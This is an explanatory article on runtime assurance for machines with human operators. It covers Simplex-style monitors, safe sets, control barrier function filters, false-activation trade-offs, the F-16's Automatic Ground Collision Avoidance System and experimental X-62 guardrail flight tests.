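# Runtime Assurance and Safety Monitors for Systems with Human Operators

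## How a runtime monitor bounds a machine that a person operates

Runtime assurance keeps a machine safe by checking its commands while it operates and changing those that would lead to harm. The component that checks the commands, called a runtime monitor, can sit between a pilot and an aircraft's control surfaces, a train driver and the motors, or a patient and a drug pump. Most of the time it passes commands through unchanged. Engineers use it alongside the older approach of proving and testing as much as possible before the machine enters service, because some sources of commands are hard to verify this way, most obviously people, but also large control programs and trained neural networks.

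Several fields developed runtime assurance independently, so it has many names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists safety filtering, emergency braking, conflict resolution and sandboxing among them. A closely related function in aviation, envelope protection, stops commands from taking an aircraft beyond its aerodynamic, structural or operating limits.

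### The parts

Control engineers call the machine the plant, whether it is a factory or an aircraft. The primary controller is the person or system that normally issues the commands. The monitor compares the plant's state, and usually the latest command, with a safety limit. The backup controller takes over near that limit with a simple, trusted response, such as full braking or a climb.

Many times a second, the primary controller produces a desired command and the monitor turns it into an actual command. The actual command must keep the plant within its limits and, as far as that allows, should stay close to the desired one.

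The monitor needs the state of the plant and the desired command, but not the reason for the command. A proof that the monitor works therefore holds whether the command is careful, accidental or a deliberate attempt to crash. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the primary controller changes. When the primary controller is a person, engineers need no new proof for a new pilot, or for the same pilot after sleeping badly.

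Sha (2008) gives a medical example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. After major surgery, a patient can press a button on an infusion pump to get more morphine, which can kill in large doses. Sha calls the patient an "impossible to verify component" of the device. Testing cannot show that people in pain will press the button only when it is safe, yet the pump as a whole has to be safe.

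Sha illustrates this with sorting a list. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove that a fast one is. They let the fast program rearrange the items but block it from adding, deleting or altering any. A small piece of code then checks whether the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination always sorts correctly, and it would do so even if a person replaced the fast program.

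Steering a machine is harder than this, because often nobody can say whether a given steering command is correct. In Sha's approach, the monitor only has to check whether the simple controller could still handle the state that the command leads to. If so, the monitor lets the command through, even if it looks odd.

Sha lists what engineers still have to verify: that faults in the unverified part cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, that the trusted parts run on time, and that they function correctly under every fault the designers have allowed for. The arrangement fails if one fault, such as a bad sensor, disables both the primary controller and its safeguard, which is called a common-cause failure. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), adds shared power, memory and processor scheduling as possible causes. A monitor also adds cost and more components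 that can fail, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one wherever a simple, testable controller could do the job alone.

### Where the design came from

Most later work on runtime monitors builds on the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha's group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. It started as a tool for software updates. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because a faulty update could stop production or worse. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the output that the majority agreed on, but this works badly for updates. If engineers update a minority of the copies, the rest outvote them and the update has no effect. If they update the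 majority, a bug brings down the system.

Simplex let the old and new programs behave differently as long as both kept the plant within the same limits. Sha and colleagues sorted the plant's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states, which are neither. A trusted safety unit could sit between the new software and the rest of the system. In demonstrations, they had a personal computer balance an upside-down pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran. Audience members could add any bugs they liked, but their changes could only improve the balancing, not degrade it.

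In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, treats Simplex more generally as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's favourite practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller derives from the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the region where the secondary controller could keep it stable. Confidence in the secondary controller rests largely on more than 25 years of use.

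### The constraint set and the safe set

The monitor works only if it acts early enough. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no safety limit. If the limit is "do not hit the wall", a car belongs to the constraint set until it touches the wall. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has broken no limit but can no longer avoid hitting it. The safe set contains only those states in the constraint set from which the machine can still respect the limits for all future time.

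The boundary can be calculated exactly for a vehicle that drives straight at a wall with brakes that can reduce its speed by at most 1 unit per second. Under full braking from speed v, it stops in v seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/2 units of distance. At distance d from the wall, it can stop in time only if v²/2 ≤ d, so its highest safe speed is √(2d). At distance 8, that speed is 4. A vehicle moving at speed 5 there would need 12.5 units to stop, so a crash is already certain.

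The figure of 4 applies when the brakes come on at once. If the backup is instead a person who needs 1 second to react, the vehicle covers v units in that second and then v²/2 while braking. Setting v + v²/2 = 8 gives a highest safe speed of √17 − 1, or about 3.1. With a 2-second reaction, it is about 2.5. Both results apply to a vehicle that holds a steady speed until the person reacts. If the person is still accelerating at 1 unit during a 1-second reaction, the limit at distance 8 is about 2.2.

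A mistake in this assumption can cause a crash even if the brakes, sensors and software all work perfectly. If designers plan for the person to respond in 1 second and permit a speed of 3.1, but the person takes 2 seconds, the vehicle hits the wall at a speed of about 2.5.

A safe set therefore depends on both the machine and its backup. Hobbs and colleagues state formally that safety in this sense is a property of the plant and its controller together, and is undefined without a controller. If a person replaces a computer as the backup, the safe set shrinks, even though the vehicle and the wall stay the same.

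### Computing the safe set or simulating the backup

Engineers can compute the safe set in advance and store it as a formula or a table, so during operation the monitor only has to check whether the current state is in the set. For the wall, the formula takes one line of algebra. For an aircraft or a robot arm, which has many interacting variables, the computation is often infeasible. The methods that do succeed tend to leave out many safe states, so the monitor intervenes earlier than it needs to.

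The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during operation. Suppose the vehicle is 8 units from an obstacle and moving at speed 3.9, and the driver asks for full acceleration of 1 unit. The monitor calculates that a tenth of a second later the vehicle would be 7.6 units away and moving at speed 4.0. It then simulates full braking from that point and predicts a collision, because the vehicle would need 8 units to stop. It therefore rejects the command and brakes immediately, while the vehicle can still stop in time.

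A simulation cannot run forever, so it has to end in a state that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely. For a car, that state can be standing still. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so designers may use a circling path instead. A well-known use of the simulation method is a fighter recovery system that projects a pull-up against a terrain map.

Simulation copes well with change, because a new obstacle or a different load only means new inputs. But its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach, and because it tests the path at separate moments, it can miss a brief violation between two of them. Engineers can allow for wind, worn brakes and other disturbances by simulating a range of possible paths and requiring every one to end safely, but this takes more computation and makes the monitor intervene earlier. When the backup is a person, the simulation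 has to include the person too, and the 1-second delay above is about the crudest way to do that.

### Switching, filtering and latching

A Simplex monitor switches between two controllers, so the plant receives either the primary controller's command or the backup's. This simple logic is easier to verify, but its interventions can be abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues mention a car that can only intervene by braking at full force. Near the safety boundary, the monitor may also switch back and forth many times a second, which wears out equipment and is unpleasant for anyone on board.

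A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as it can. In the wall example, the quantity 2d − v² measures the remaining margin: it is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. A filter can limit how fast this margin shrinks, with a tighter limit as it approaches zero. (A function used in this way is a control barrier function.) Take a simple version of the rule, under which the margin may shrink each second by no more than its present size. The highest permitted acceleration is then (2d − v²)/(2v) − 1. A driver at distance 8 who keeps asking for full acceleration would get the following:

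| Speed at distance 8 | Acceleration the driver asks for | Acceleration the vehicle gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 (no change) |
| 3 | 1 | about 0.17 |
| 3.5 | 1 | about −0.46 (moderate braking) |
| 4 | 1 | −1 (full braking) |

The filter starts acting sooner and more gently than a switch would, but it needs more computation because it solves a small optimisation problem each time. How soon it acts is a design choice, and a different rule for the margin would change the numbers in the table.

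After a monitor switches to the backup, it needs a rule for when to return control to the primary controller. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the state is safe again. If the driver still has a foot on the accelerator, this causes the flipping described above. A latched monitor keeps the backup engaged until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the machine reaching a particular position, or a person deliberately taking over after looking at the problem. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and then return control, from reversionary controllers, which finish the rest of the task in a simpler way.

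### Four places for a person

So far the person has mostly been the primary controller, but in the wall example the person became the backup and the safe speed dropped. People can have four roles around a monitored machine. Each role needs a different human model, meaning any assumption about people that designers build into a system or its safety argument.

Designers need to model a person least when the monitor bounds that person's commands. The monitor treats the commands as arbitrary, so the safety argument holds whether the person is skilled, panicking or unconscious. Designers still need to consider human behaviour if they want to avoid needless interventions. The engineers of the fighter recovery system counted an activation as acceptable if it came after an alert pilot would have acted, so they had to find out when alert pilots act.

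The demands are much heavier in a human fallback, a design in which a person is expected to notice a failure and take over. The person now fills the role of the backup controller, which Sha's argument requires to be simple and verified. The human model has to predict whether the person will notice the problem, how long they will take to understand it, and whether they will respond correctly. An average reaction time is a poor choice, since roughly half of responses will be slower. Gao and colleagues write that human takeover needs a bounded handover delay, and that a robot needs a safe way to wait if the delay could outlast the remaining margin. Waiting safely can be difficult because, although a wheeled robot can often just stop, a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.

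Some monitors track the person as well as the machine. A camera can measure where a driver's eyes point, and a sensor can detect hands on the steering wheel. But safety depends on whether the driver could take over in time, which no sensor measures directly, so a human model has to estimate it from these measurements. The estimate can be too high or too low, because people can look at a road without taking it in and can glance away while still following events.

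The model also has to predict where people near the machine, who may have no controls, could be by the time it stops. If the wall is replaced by a pedestrian walking toward the vehicle at speed 1, the pedestrian covers v units in the v seconds the vehicle needs to brake. The highest safe speed at distance 8 is then about 3.1 again, even if braking starts instantly. For industrial robots, Gao and colleagues describe protective distances that account for the motion of people and machines, reaction and stopping times, and measurement uncertainty. Where designers allow contact, they also need figures for how much force a human body can tolerate.

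One person can have several of these roles at once. A driver who uses automated steering may be the fallback for the steering, be monitored by a camera, and still set the speed.

### False activations and missed detections

A monitor can make two kinds of error: a false activation, when it intervenes although no violation is imminent, and a missed detection, when it fails to intervene although one is. If the sensors and backup stay the same, designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

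Suppose the sensor that measures distance to the wall can be wrong by up to 2 units in either direction. If it reads 8, the true distance is between 6 and 10. A monitor that must prevent every crash has to assume 6, so it brakes when the speed reaches √12, about 3.5. If the wall is really 10 units away, the vehicle stops with 4 units to spare, and the driver could have waited more than a second longer and still stopped without help. Designers could raise the limit to 4 to reduce unnecessary braking. But a vehicle travelling at 4 needs 8 units to stop, so it would crash if the wall were really 6 units away. Moving the threshold reduces either unnecessary braking or crashes at the expense of the other, while a more accurate sensor would reduce both.

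Where to set the threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter recovery system, where an unnecessary manoeuvre disrupts the mission, with lift doors, where failing to detect a person in the doorway is far worse than reopening for no reason. False activations also reduce operators' confidence in the monitor, and an operator who switches it off loses its protection. The threshold can also depend on how much human supervision is available. ThriftyDAgger, a robot training method that Gao and colleagues discuss, asks a human supervisor for help when the robot's situation looks new or risky, and adjusts its thresholds to match the supervisor's availability.

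A monitor's errors are hard to count. If it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash, or none may have been coming. Gao and colleagues note that an alarm is not false just because the failure was prevented, so engineers need independent evidence of what would have happened if the monitor had not acted.

### Four words for showing that it works

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish four related terms that engineers use when showing that a monitor is good enough. Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that the system works as intended. Certification determines whether the system conforms to criteria or standards for systems of its kind.

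The amount of evidence usually depends on how bad a failure would be. In the flight control system that Sha describes, the autopilot meets the most demanding level of an aviation software standard, while the guidance program that sends it commands meets a level two steps lower.

Verification can show that the software in the wall example correctly applies a 1-second reaction time, but validating the assumption that people react within 1 second requires studying people. It is hard to make such studies large enough to measure rare failures. Civil aviation asks for evidence about failures as rare as one in a billion flight hours, whereas 50 trials without a failure only establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent.

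## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a runtime monitor that pulls a fighter aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The pilot is the primary controller, and the backup is an autopilot that flies one manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the system over almost three decades, and the Air Force began fitting it to its F-16s in September 2014.

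Automatic ground collision avoidance is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have passed out, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target. Before the system entered service, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force had lost 87 F-16s and 69 lives to such accidents since 1979. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, these accidents account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

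### A recovery in May 2016

On 5 May 2016 a student pilot from an allied country was practising air combat over Arizona, with his instructor in a second F-16. As he pulled into a hard turn, the acceleration drained blood from his brain and he passed out. Reported figures for the turn range from about 8 to nearly 9 times the force of gravity (g). *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (The Aviationist, 2016) gives up to 8.4 g. The engine was still at full power, and the turn became a dive from just over 17,000 feet.

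A recording from the head-up display, which projects flight data in front of the pilot, shows what happened next. The first two rows below come from Jalopnik's *Watch An F-16 Save The Life Of Its Unconscious Pilot*, and the figures in the third come from AviationSafetyX Wiki's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*.

| Altitude | Speed | Dive angle | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,320 feet | 587 knots | almost 50° | The instructor calls "recover" |
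| 10,800 feet, 2 seconds later | 613 knots | 55° | He calls again |
| 8,760 feet, about 2 seconds after that | 652 knots | almost 55° | He calls a third time, and Auto GCAS starts the recovery |

Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up its nose. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a later meeting between the student, whose call sign is Ocho, and some of the system's testers. Ocho remembered waking to the word "recover", being confused for a second and then seeing the ground coming up very fast. He pulled up immediately, but the automatic recovery had already begun, so his pull only added to it.

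The aircraft was losing about 900 feet every second, so 8,760 feet was not as early as it may seem for a system that waits until the last moment. At constant speed, a 5 g pull-up from that dive uses about 3,800 feet before the nose is level, and the aircraft first has to roll upright.

### From sensors to pull-up

Auto GCAS repeatedly simulates its backup manoeuvre to determine when to act. NASA's project manager described the steps in a 2009 slide presentation (Skoog, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*).

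The software first needs the aircraft's position and motion, as well as its weight, configuration and available thrust, because a heavily loaded aircraft pulls up differently from an empty one. The aircraft's existing sensors supply this data.

The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights, and the software scans a fan-shaped or circular area of it. The software sorts the points in that area by distance and keeps only the highest one in each distance band. This produces a side view of the terrain, which a computer can check much faster than a full three-dimensional landscape. The simplification is conservative because it treats a peak slightly to one side as if it were straight ahead.

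The predicted path has three phases. At first the aircraft keeps moving much as before, because the autopilot's commands take time to take effect. It then rolls to wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Finally, it climbs away in a straight line.

The navigation data, the map and the autopilot all have errors, so the software adds safety buffers when it compares the predicted path with the terrain. When the path touches the buffered terrain, the autopilot takes control and the system notifies the pilot. The system returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues therefore class it as a temporarily latched monitor.

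The F-16 version always uses the same manoeuvre. Engineers can verify a single manoeuvre thoroughly in advance, and pilots liked this one because it matched their training. The drawback is that Auto GCAS checks only whether the aircraft can still climb over a ridge, while a pilot flying up a valley may be planning to turn away from it. Some designs for less agile aircraft choose among three or more manoeuvres, and a common rule is to wait until only one of them would still work. Auto ACAS, a related system for avoiding other aircraft, evaluates nine manoeuvres.

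### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order looks backwards for a collision avoidance system.

Avoiding harm comes first because the software runs on every flight, while hardly any flight comes close to hitting the ground. Suppose one flight in 100,000 would hit the ground without the monitor, and the monitor prevents all of these crashes. If the monitor itself caused a crash on one flight in 50,000, the fleet would lose twice as many aircraft as before. When Auto GCAS fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than in an F-16 without it, whereas a wrong manoeuvre near the ground could kill a pilot who was in no danger. Skoog's version of the first requirement is that the system should manoeuvre only with "reasonable certainty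 that it will not make the situation worse".

Avoiding interference comes second because fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, and they will switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting them. The Air Force had already seen this with systems that only gave warnings. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reports that the main limitation of those systems was the number of needless warnings, which pilots quickly learned to ignore or silence by turning the equipment off.

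The first two requirements keep Auto GCAS from starting a recovery in several situations:

- during aerial refuelling, when an abrupt roll could hit the tanker
- during landing, when the pilot is flying towards the ground intentionally
- when a subsystem it depends on has failed
- when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is so high that a hard pull could cause a loss of control
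- when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, in which case the system has to inform the pilot

The system sacrifices the third requirement in each of these cases. For example, it does not automatically recover the aircraft if the pilot passes out while flying very slowly near the ground.

"Do no harm" also covers the pilot's body. An abrupt roll followed by a 5 g pull is hard on a pilot who may already be unconscious, so the flight tests had to check that recoveries stayed within human physiological limits.

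### How pilots set the 1.5-second threshold

To avoid interfering, the designers had to know when an alert pilot would pull up without help. They measured this as time available, which is how much longer the recovery could be delayed before the aircraft would just scrape the ground. When it reaches zero, the pilot or autopilot must start the recovery immediately. Skoog prefers to measure time rather than distance because 500 feet is plenty of room in a shallow descent and almost none in a steep dive.

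In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors (how many g they were pulling). Each pilot started a recovery when they reached their own comfort limit. After every run, the pilots rated the timing of the recovery, their anxiety, and how precise and aggressive the manoeuvre was.

From these results the researchers chose a 1.5-second criterion, under which an automatic recovery that starts with less time available does not count as a nuisance. They reasoned that a conscious pilot who knew which way was up would already have reacted, according to an Aviation Today (2018) interview with the test pilot Flynn.

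The system therefore has to activate within the last 1.5 seconds before a crash becomes unavoidable. If it activates earlier, it may interrupt a pilot who has everything under control. The buffers for every error in the map, the sensors and the prediction have to fit within those 1.5 seconds.

In the 2016 dive, 1.5 seconds corresponded to about 1,350 feet of altitude, which leaves room for large buffers. An F-16 descending at 5 degrees and 500 knots over flat ground loses about 74 feet per second, or about 110 feet in 1.5 seconds. A modest error in the terrain map can use up most of those 110 feet.

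The designers assume that an alert pilot would have pulled up by the time 1.5 seconds are left, so they infer that a pilot who has not done so probably needs help. The recovery itself does not require anyone to react within 1.5 seconds. If a bold pilot would have waited until 1 second was left, this assumption leads to an unwanted pull-up, whereas an error of the same size can lead to a crash when a person is the fallback.

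The study still has limits. Its pilots knew they were about to dive at the ground, and their main task was to judge the recovery. A pilot aiming at a target in combat might accept a smaller margin. Pilots also differ, so a single threshold will suit some better than others.

### Override, off switch and sensor checks

Auto GCAS partly deals with these differences by letting pilots choose between two protection levels. The "norm" mode has buffers that suit most flying. The "min" mode has smaller buffers, which give less protection but let a pilot fly very low without unwanted pull-ups.

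A pilot can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off or start a recovery by hand. Manual recovery is useful to pilots who realise that they are disoriented.

These controls weaken the guarantee that a runtime monitor offers in theory, because Auto GCAS limits the pilot's commands only if the pilot has left it on and does not override it. A disoriented pilot who feels sure the aircraft is upright could override a correct recovery. But the controls also let pilots stop the software when they can see that it has made a mistake.

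Software mistakes are most likely to be dangerous when the data are wrong. Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's existing sensors, so one bad sensor could cause errors in both the pilot's instruments and the monitor, which is the common-cause problem again. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failure in the inertial navigation system, which measures the aircraft's motion and orientation. Given the wrong orientation data, the autopilot could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

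Engineers can guard against this by checking that components keep sending regular "heartbeat" signals and that incoming values are plausible. On the F-16, hardware and software tests called System Wide Integrity Management check for single faults that could defeat the monitor. If a supporting subsystem fails, Auto GCAS becomes inactive until the fault is gone. The system combines satellite navigation data with the digital terrain map, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so it depends on both.

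### Whether pilots would leave it on

Fighter pilots were among those who opposed the idea at first, Skoog recalled in Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*. Psychologists later studied how pilots came to trust Auto GCAS, and Hobbs and colleagues summarise several of their findings. Pilots trusted the system more because they could turn it off. Training and head-up display indicators helped them understand what it was doing. Test pilots also trusted it more when they knew it was 98 per cent reliable.

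People tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, so its errors quickly damage their trust. During the research, one pilot said that a single false fly-up, an automatic pull-up with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. This is one person's prediction and does not show how many pilots would do so, but the designers had good reason to take it seriously after their experience with the earlier warning systems.

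Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one design can prevent 98 per cent of crashes into the ground, but 30 per cent of pilots find it annoying and fly with it off. If those pilots face the same danger as the others, it prevents about 69 per cent of crashes. A less sensitive design that can prevent only 90 per cent would do better if everyone left it on.

Pilots can also trust a monitor too much. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, Tucker Hamilton, who directed the F-35 test force, warned pilots against relying on Auto GCAS. Pilots who dived lower because they expected it to save them would be in more danger whenever a failed sensor or low airspeed made it unavailable, but his warning is not evidence that pilots do this.

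### The tests behind the decision to install it

Engineers worked on automatic ground and air collision avoidance on a research F-16 for 22 years before the final test programme. According to Skoog, they had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight with over 40 evaluation pilots by 2009, and the technology had saved the research aircraft in 1995. *F-16 Reference* records that an American and Swedish team made 29 flights in the autumn of 1998, with more than 350 test manoeuvres, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides.

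Flight tests of the version that pilots would use in service began at Edwards Air Force Base in California in 2009. They covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, upright and inverted flight, and various loads and types of terrain.

The testers needed to fly towards the ground without relying on unproven software to keep the crew alive. For smooth terrain, they planned to simulate every run beforehand and begin with recoveries that started with at least 4 seconds available. For selected accident scenarios, they would then go down to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew reached its comfort limit. Control room staff watched the altitude, speed, dive angle and bank angle. If they called for an abort before the automatic recovery, the pilot was to squeeze the gun trigger to start the recovery manually.

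The plan did not go below 1.5 seconds remaining, although on an ordinary flight Auto GCAS should act later than that. Evidence about the last 1.5 seconds therefore had to come largely from simulation, and one purpose of the test flights was to check that the simulation was accurate.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure by autumn 2010. A report in Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a similar count of about 1,600 recoveries in 141 flight hours. If the fly-ups were independent and resembled real emergencies, 1,670 successes in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 560 fail. Both assumptions favour the system, because the testers planned each run and repeated some with smaller and smaller margins.

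Showing that false fly-ups are rare is harder, because they can occur at any time in normal flying. Even if none had occurred in 141 hours, the same calculation would only rule out rates above about one every 47 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 600 aircraft each flying 200 hours a year could have about 2,500 false fly-ups a year. The programme included an assessment under operational conditions and separate flights to look for nuisance activations, but only years of service could show whether the rate was low enough.

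The Air Force approved the system for its own aircraft, so the customer also judged whether the evidence was sufficient. Air Combat Command credits the approval to research by Mapes, who estimated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft. Skoog's slides give a return of 23 to 1. The estimates differ widely, but either would justify the cost. After the research flights, an Air Force test squadron did further tests on the production version.

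### Other aircraft

More than 600 F-16s had Auto GCAS by 2016. Older F-16s have analogue flight control computers that cannot run it, so engineers worked on adding digital cards to them.

Testing on the F-35A started at Edwards in 2018. The test force then recommended the system to the F-35 programme office in a technical report, according to NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy*. Installation began in July 2019, seven years earlier than planned, as announced in Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated Into First F-35s* (2019). The F-35B and F-35C were to follow. The programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 crashes over the life of the fleet.

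The F-22 has a simpler version that in effect sets a floor for the aircraft, which Air & Space Forces Magazine calls a "line in the sky". In 2026 the US Navy was preparing to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic warfare aircraft, according to Aviation Week. Israel's F-16s are also due to get it under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

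Civil aviation has moved more slowly. Flynn predicted in 2018 that airliners would have such a system before long, but Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today they had no plans for one. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, proposes a route to approval for light aircraft. It asks regulators to ensure that unsafe behaviour is very unlikely and that nuisance activations are limited, which closely matches the first two military requirements. An experimental version produced few nuisance activations over 53 flights and 61.3 hours, but that is too little flying to learn much about rare failures.

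### What twelve saves can prove

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli division gave the same numbers as a minimum in a talk that NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December 2026. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the newest Air Force count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

Before the system entered service, the Air Force projected that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. By Lockheed Martin's count, it has already saved more than 10 people and almost 14 aircraft.

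The saves are good evidence that Auto GCAS works in real emergencies. In one of the first, the system pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a split second before it would have hit the ground, its programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine. But counting an event as a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Even in the 2016 case, Ocho woke up at about the time the recovery began. Without Auto GCAS, he would have had to overcome his confusion and pull up hard within a second or two. He would probably have died, but the recording is not enough to be certain.

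A count of saves also cannot give a success rate, because that requires the number of failures. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the laboratory accompanies its count of saves with a list of Auto GCAS-equipped aircraft that hit the ground. Even with no failures, 12 saves in 12 emergencies would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is above about 78 per cent. The laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, but this figure began as a forecast, since Air Force officials were using it before the first operational aircraft had the system.

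Any list of failures would also need the cause of each crash. Cohen (2024), in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*, reports that an F-16C crashed after partially losing power. A collision monitor cannot repair such a fault, and it would have to stay inactive if the fault also disabled the sensors it relies on. Investigators would have to separate such cases from crashes in which the pilot had turned Auto GCAS off, the terrain map was wrong, or the system was working normally but acted too late.

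As a rough comparison, the older accident record shows 87 F-16s lost between 1979 and the early 2010s, or two to three a year, while Auto GCAS has averaged about one save a year. The difference could be due to fewer flying hours, better training or F-16s that flew without the system. To measure the effect properly, the Air Force would have to compare ground collisions per flight hour in F-16s with and without Auto GCAS, and count the false fly-ups over the same hours.

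## Flight tests that blend a pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre

Auto GCAS takes full control from the pilot for a few seconds. Guardrails, an experimental runtime monitor, instead mixes the pilot's command with a safe one, and gives the safe command more weight as the aircraft gets closer to a limit. In September 2024 it flew on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new control software. On five flights from Edwards Air Force Base, pilots deliberately tried to exceed limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the design and results in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. As far as they know, nobody had previously used control barrier functions, the mathematics behind the safety filter in the wall example, on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

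The limits were virtual boundaries. The lowest permitted altitude was 18,700 feet, so a failure would only have taken the aircraft into more open airspace.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

In the wall example, the control barrier function was the remaining margin, 2d − v². Engineers usually call this function h, and the filter accepts only commands that satisfy an inequality:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

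Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that the designers choose. α(h) is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so the margin cannot shrink once it reaches zero.

Suppose h is an aircraft's height in feet above a floor, and the designers choose α(h) = 0.1h per second. At 2,000 feet above the floor the aircraft may descend at up to 200 feet per second, at 500 feet it may descend at up to 50, and at the floor it may not descend at all. A pilot who starts at 2,000 feet and always descends as fast as the rule permits would be about 740 feet above the floor after 10 seconds and 100 feet above it after 30, and would keep getting closer without ever reaching it.

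The usual filter picks the command u that minimises ‖u − u_pilot‖² among those that satisfy the inequality. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) simulated such filters that kept an aircraft away from other aircraft and, at the same time, behind a geofence, a virtual boundary in the airspace.

Height alone is too simple a barrier for a real aircraft. Pulling the stick changes the load factor, which bends the flight path, and the rate of descent changes only after that. The pilot's command has no effect on the rate of descent at that instant, so the inequality cannot be used to separate good commands from bad ones. Molnar and colleagues describe several remedies, one of which is to build a second barrier, ḣ + α(h), that includes the rate of descent and responds to the controls.

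### Why limited controls make a barrier hard to find

The inequality is only useful if some available command satisfies it. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 500 knots, and the software may pull no more than 4 g. Under the simplified flight equations that Singletary and colleagues use, the aircraft loses about 970 feet before levelling out, even if the software applies the full 4 g immediately. If the aircraft is 500 feet above the floor, every permitted command takes it below the floor, so the filter's search for the nearest safe command has no solution.

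Molnar and colleagues point out that capping the commands at their limits, or relaxing the inequality until a solution exists, loses the formal guarantee. A valid barrier has to describe the safe set, not the constraint set, so it has to reach zero earlier, at the last moment when the available controls can still prevent a violation.

Calculating that set exactly requires solving an equation over every combination of the aircraft's state variables. The X-62 model has eight variables: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor. Even a coarse table with 100 values for each would have 10 million billion entries.

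### Simulating a backup turn

Singletary and colleagues avoid this calculation by simulating a backup manoeuvre during flight, much as Auto GCAS simulates a pull-up. The software records the smallest margin along the simulated path and checks that the path ends in a small set of states known to be safe, such as flying level and away from the geofence. The barrier value is

h = min(smallest margin along the path, margin inside the known safe set at the end)

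If the simulated path comes within 300 feet of the floor, h can be at most 300 feet, even if the aircraft is much higher now. Wherever h is zero or more, the aircraft can fly the backup without breaking a limit. After it has flown part of the backup, the rest still breaks no limit, so the aircraft stays in the set for as long as it follows the backup.

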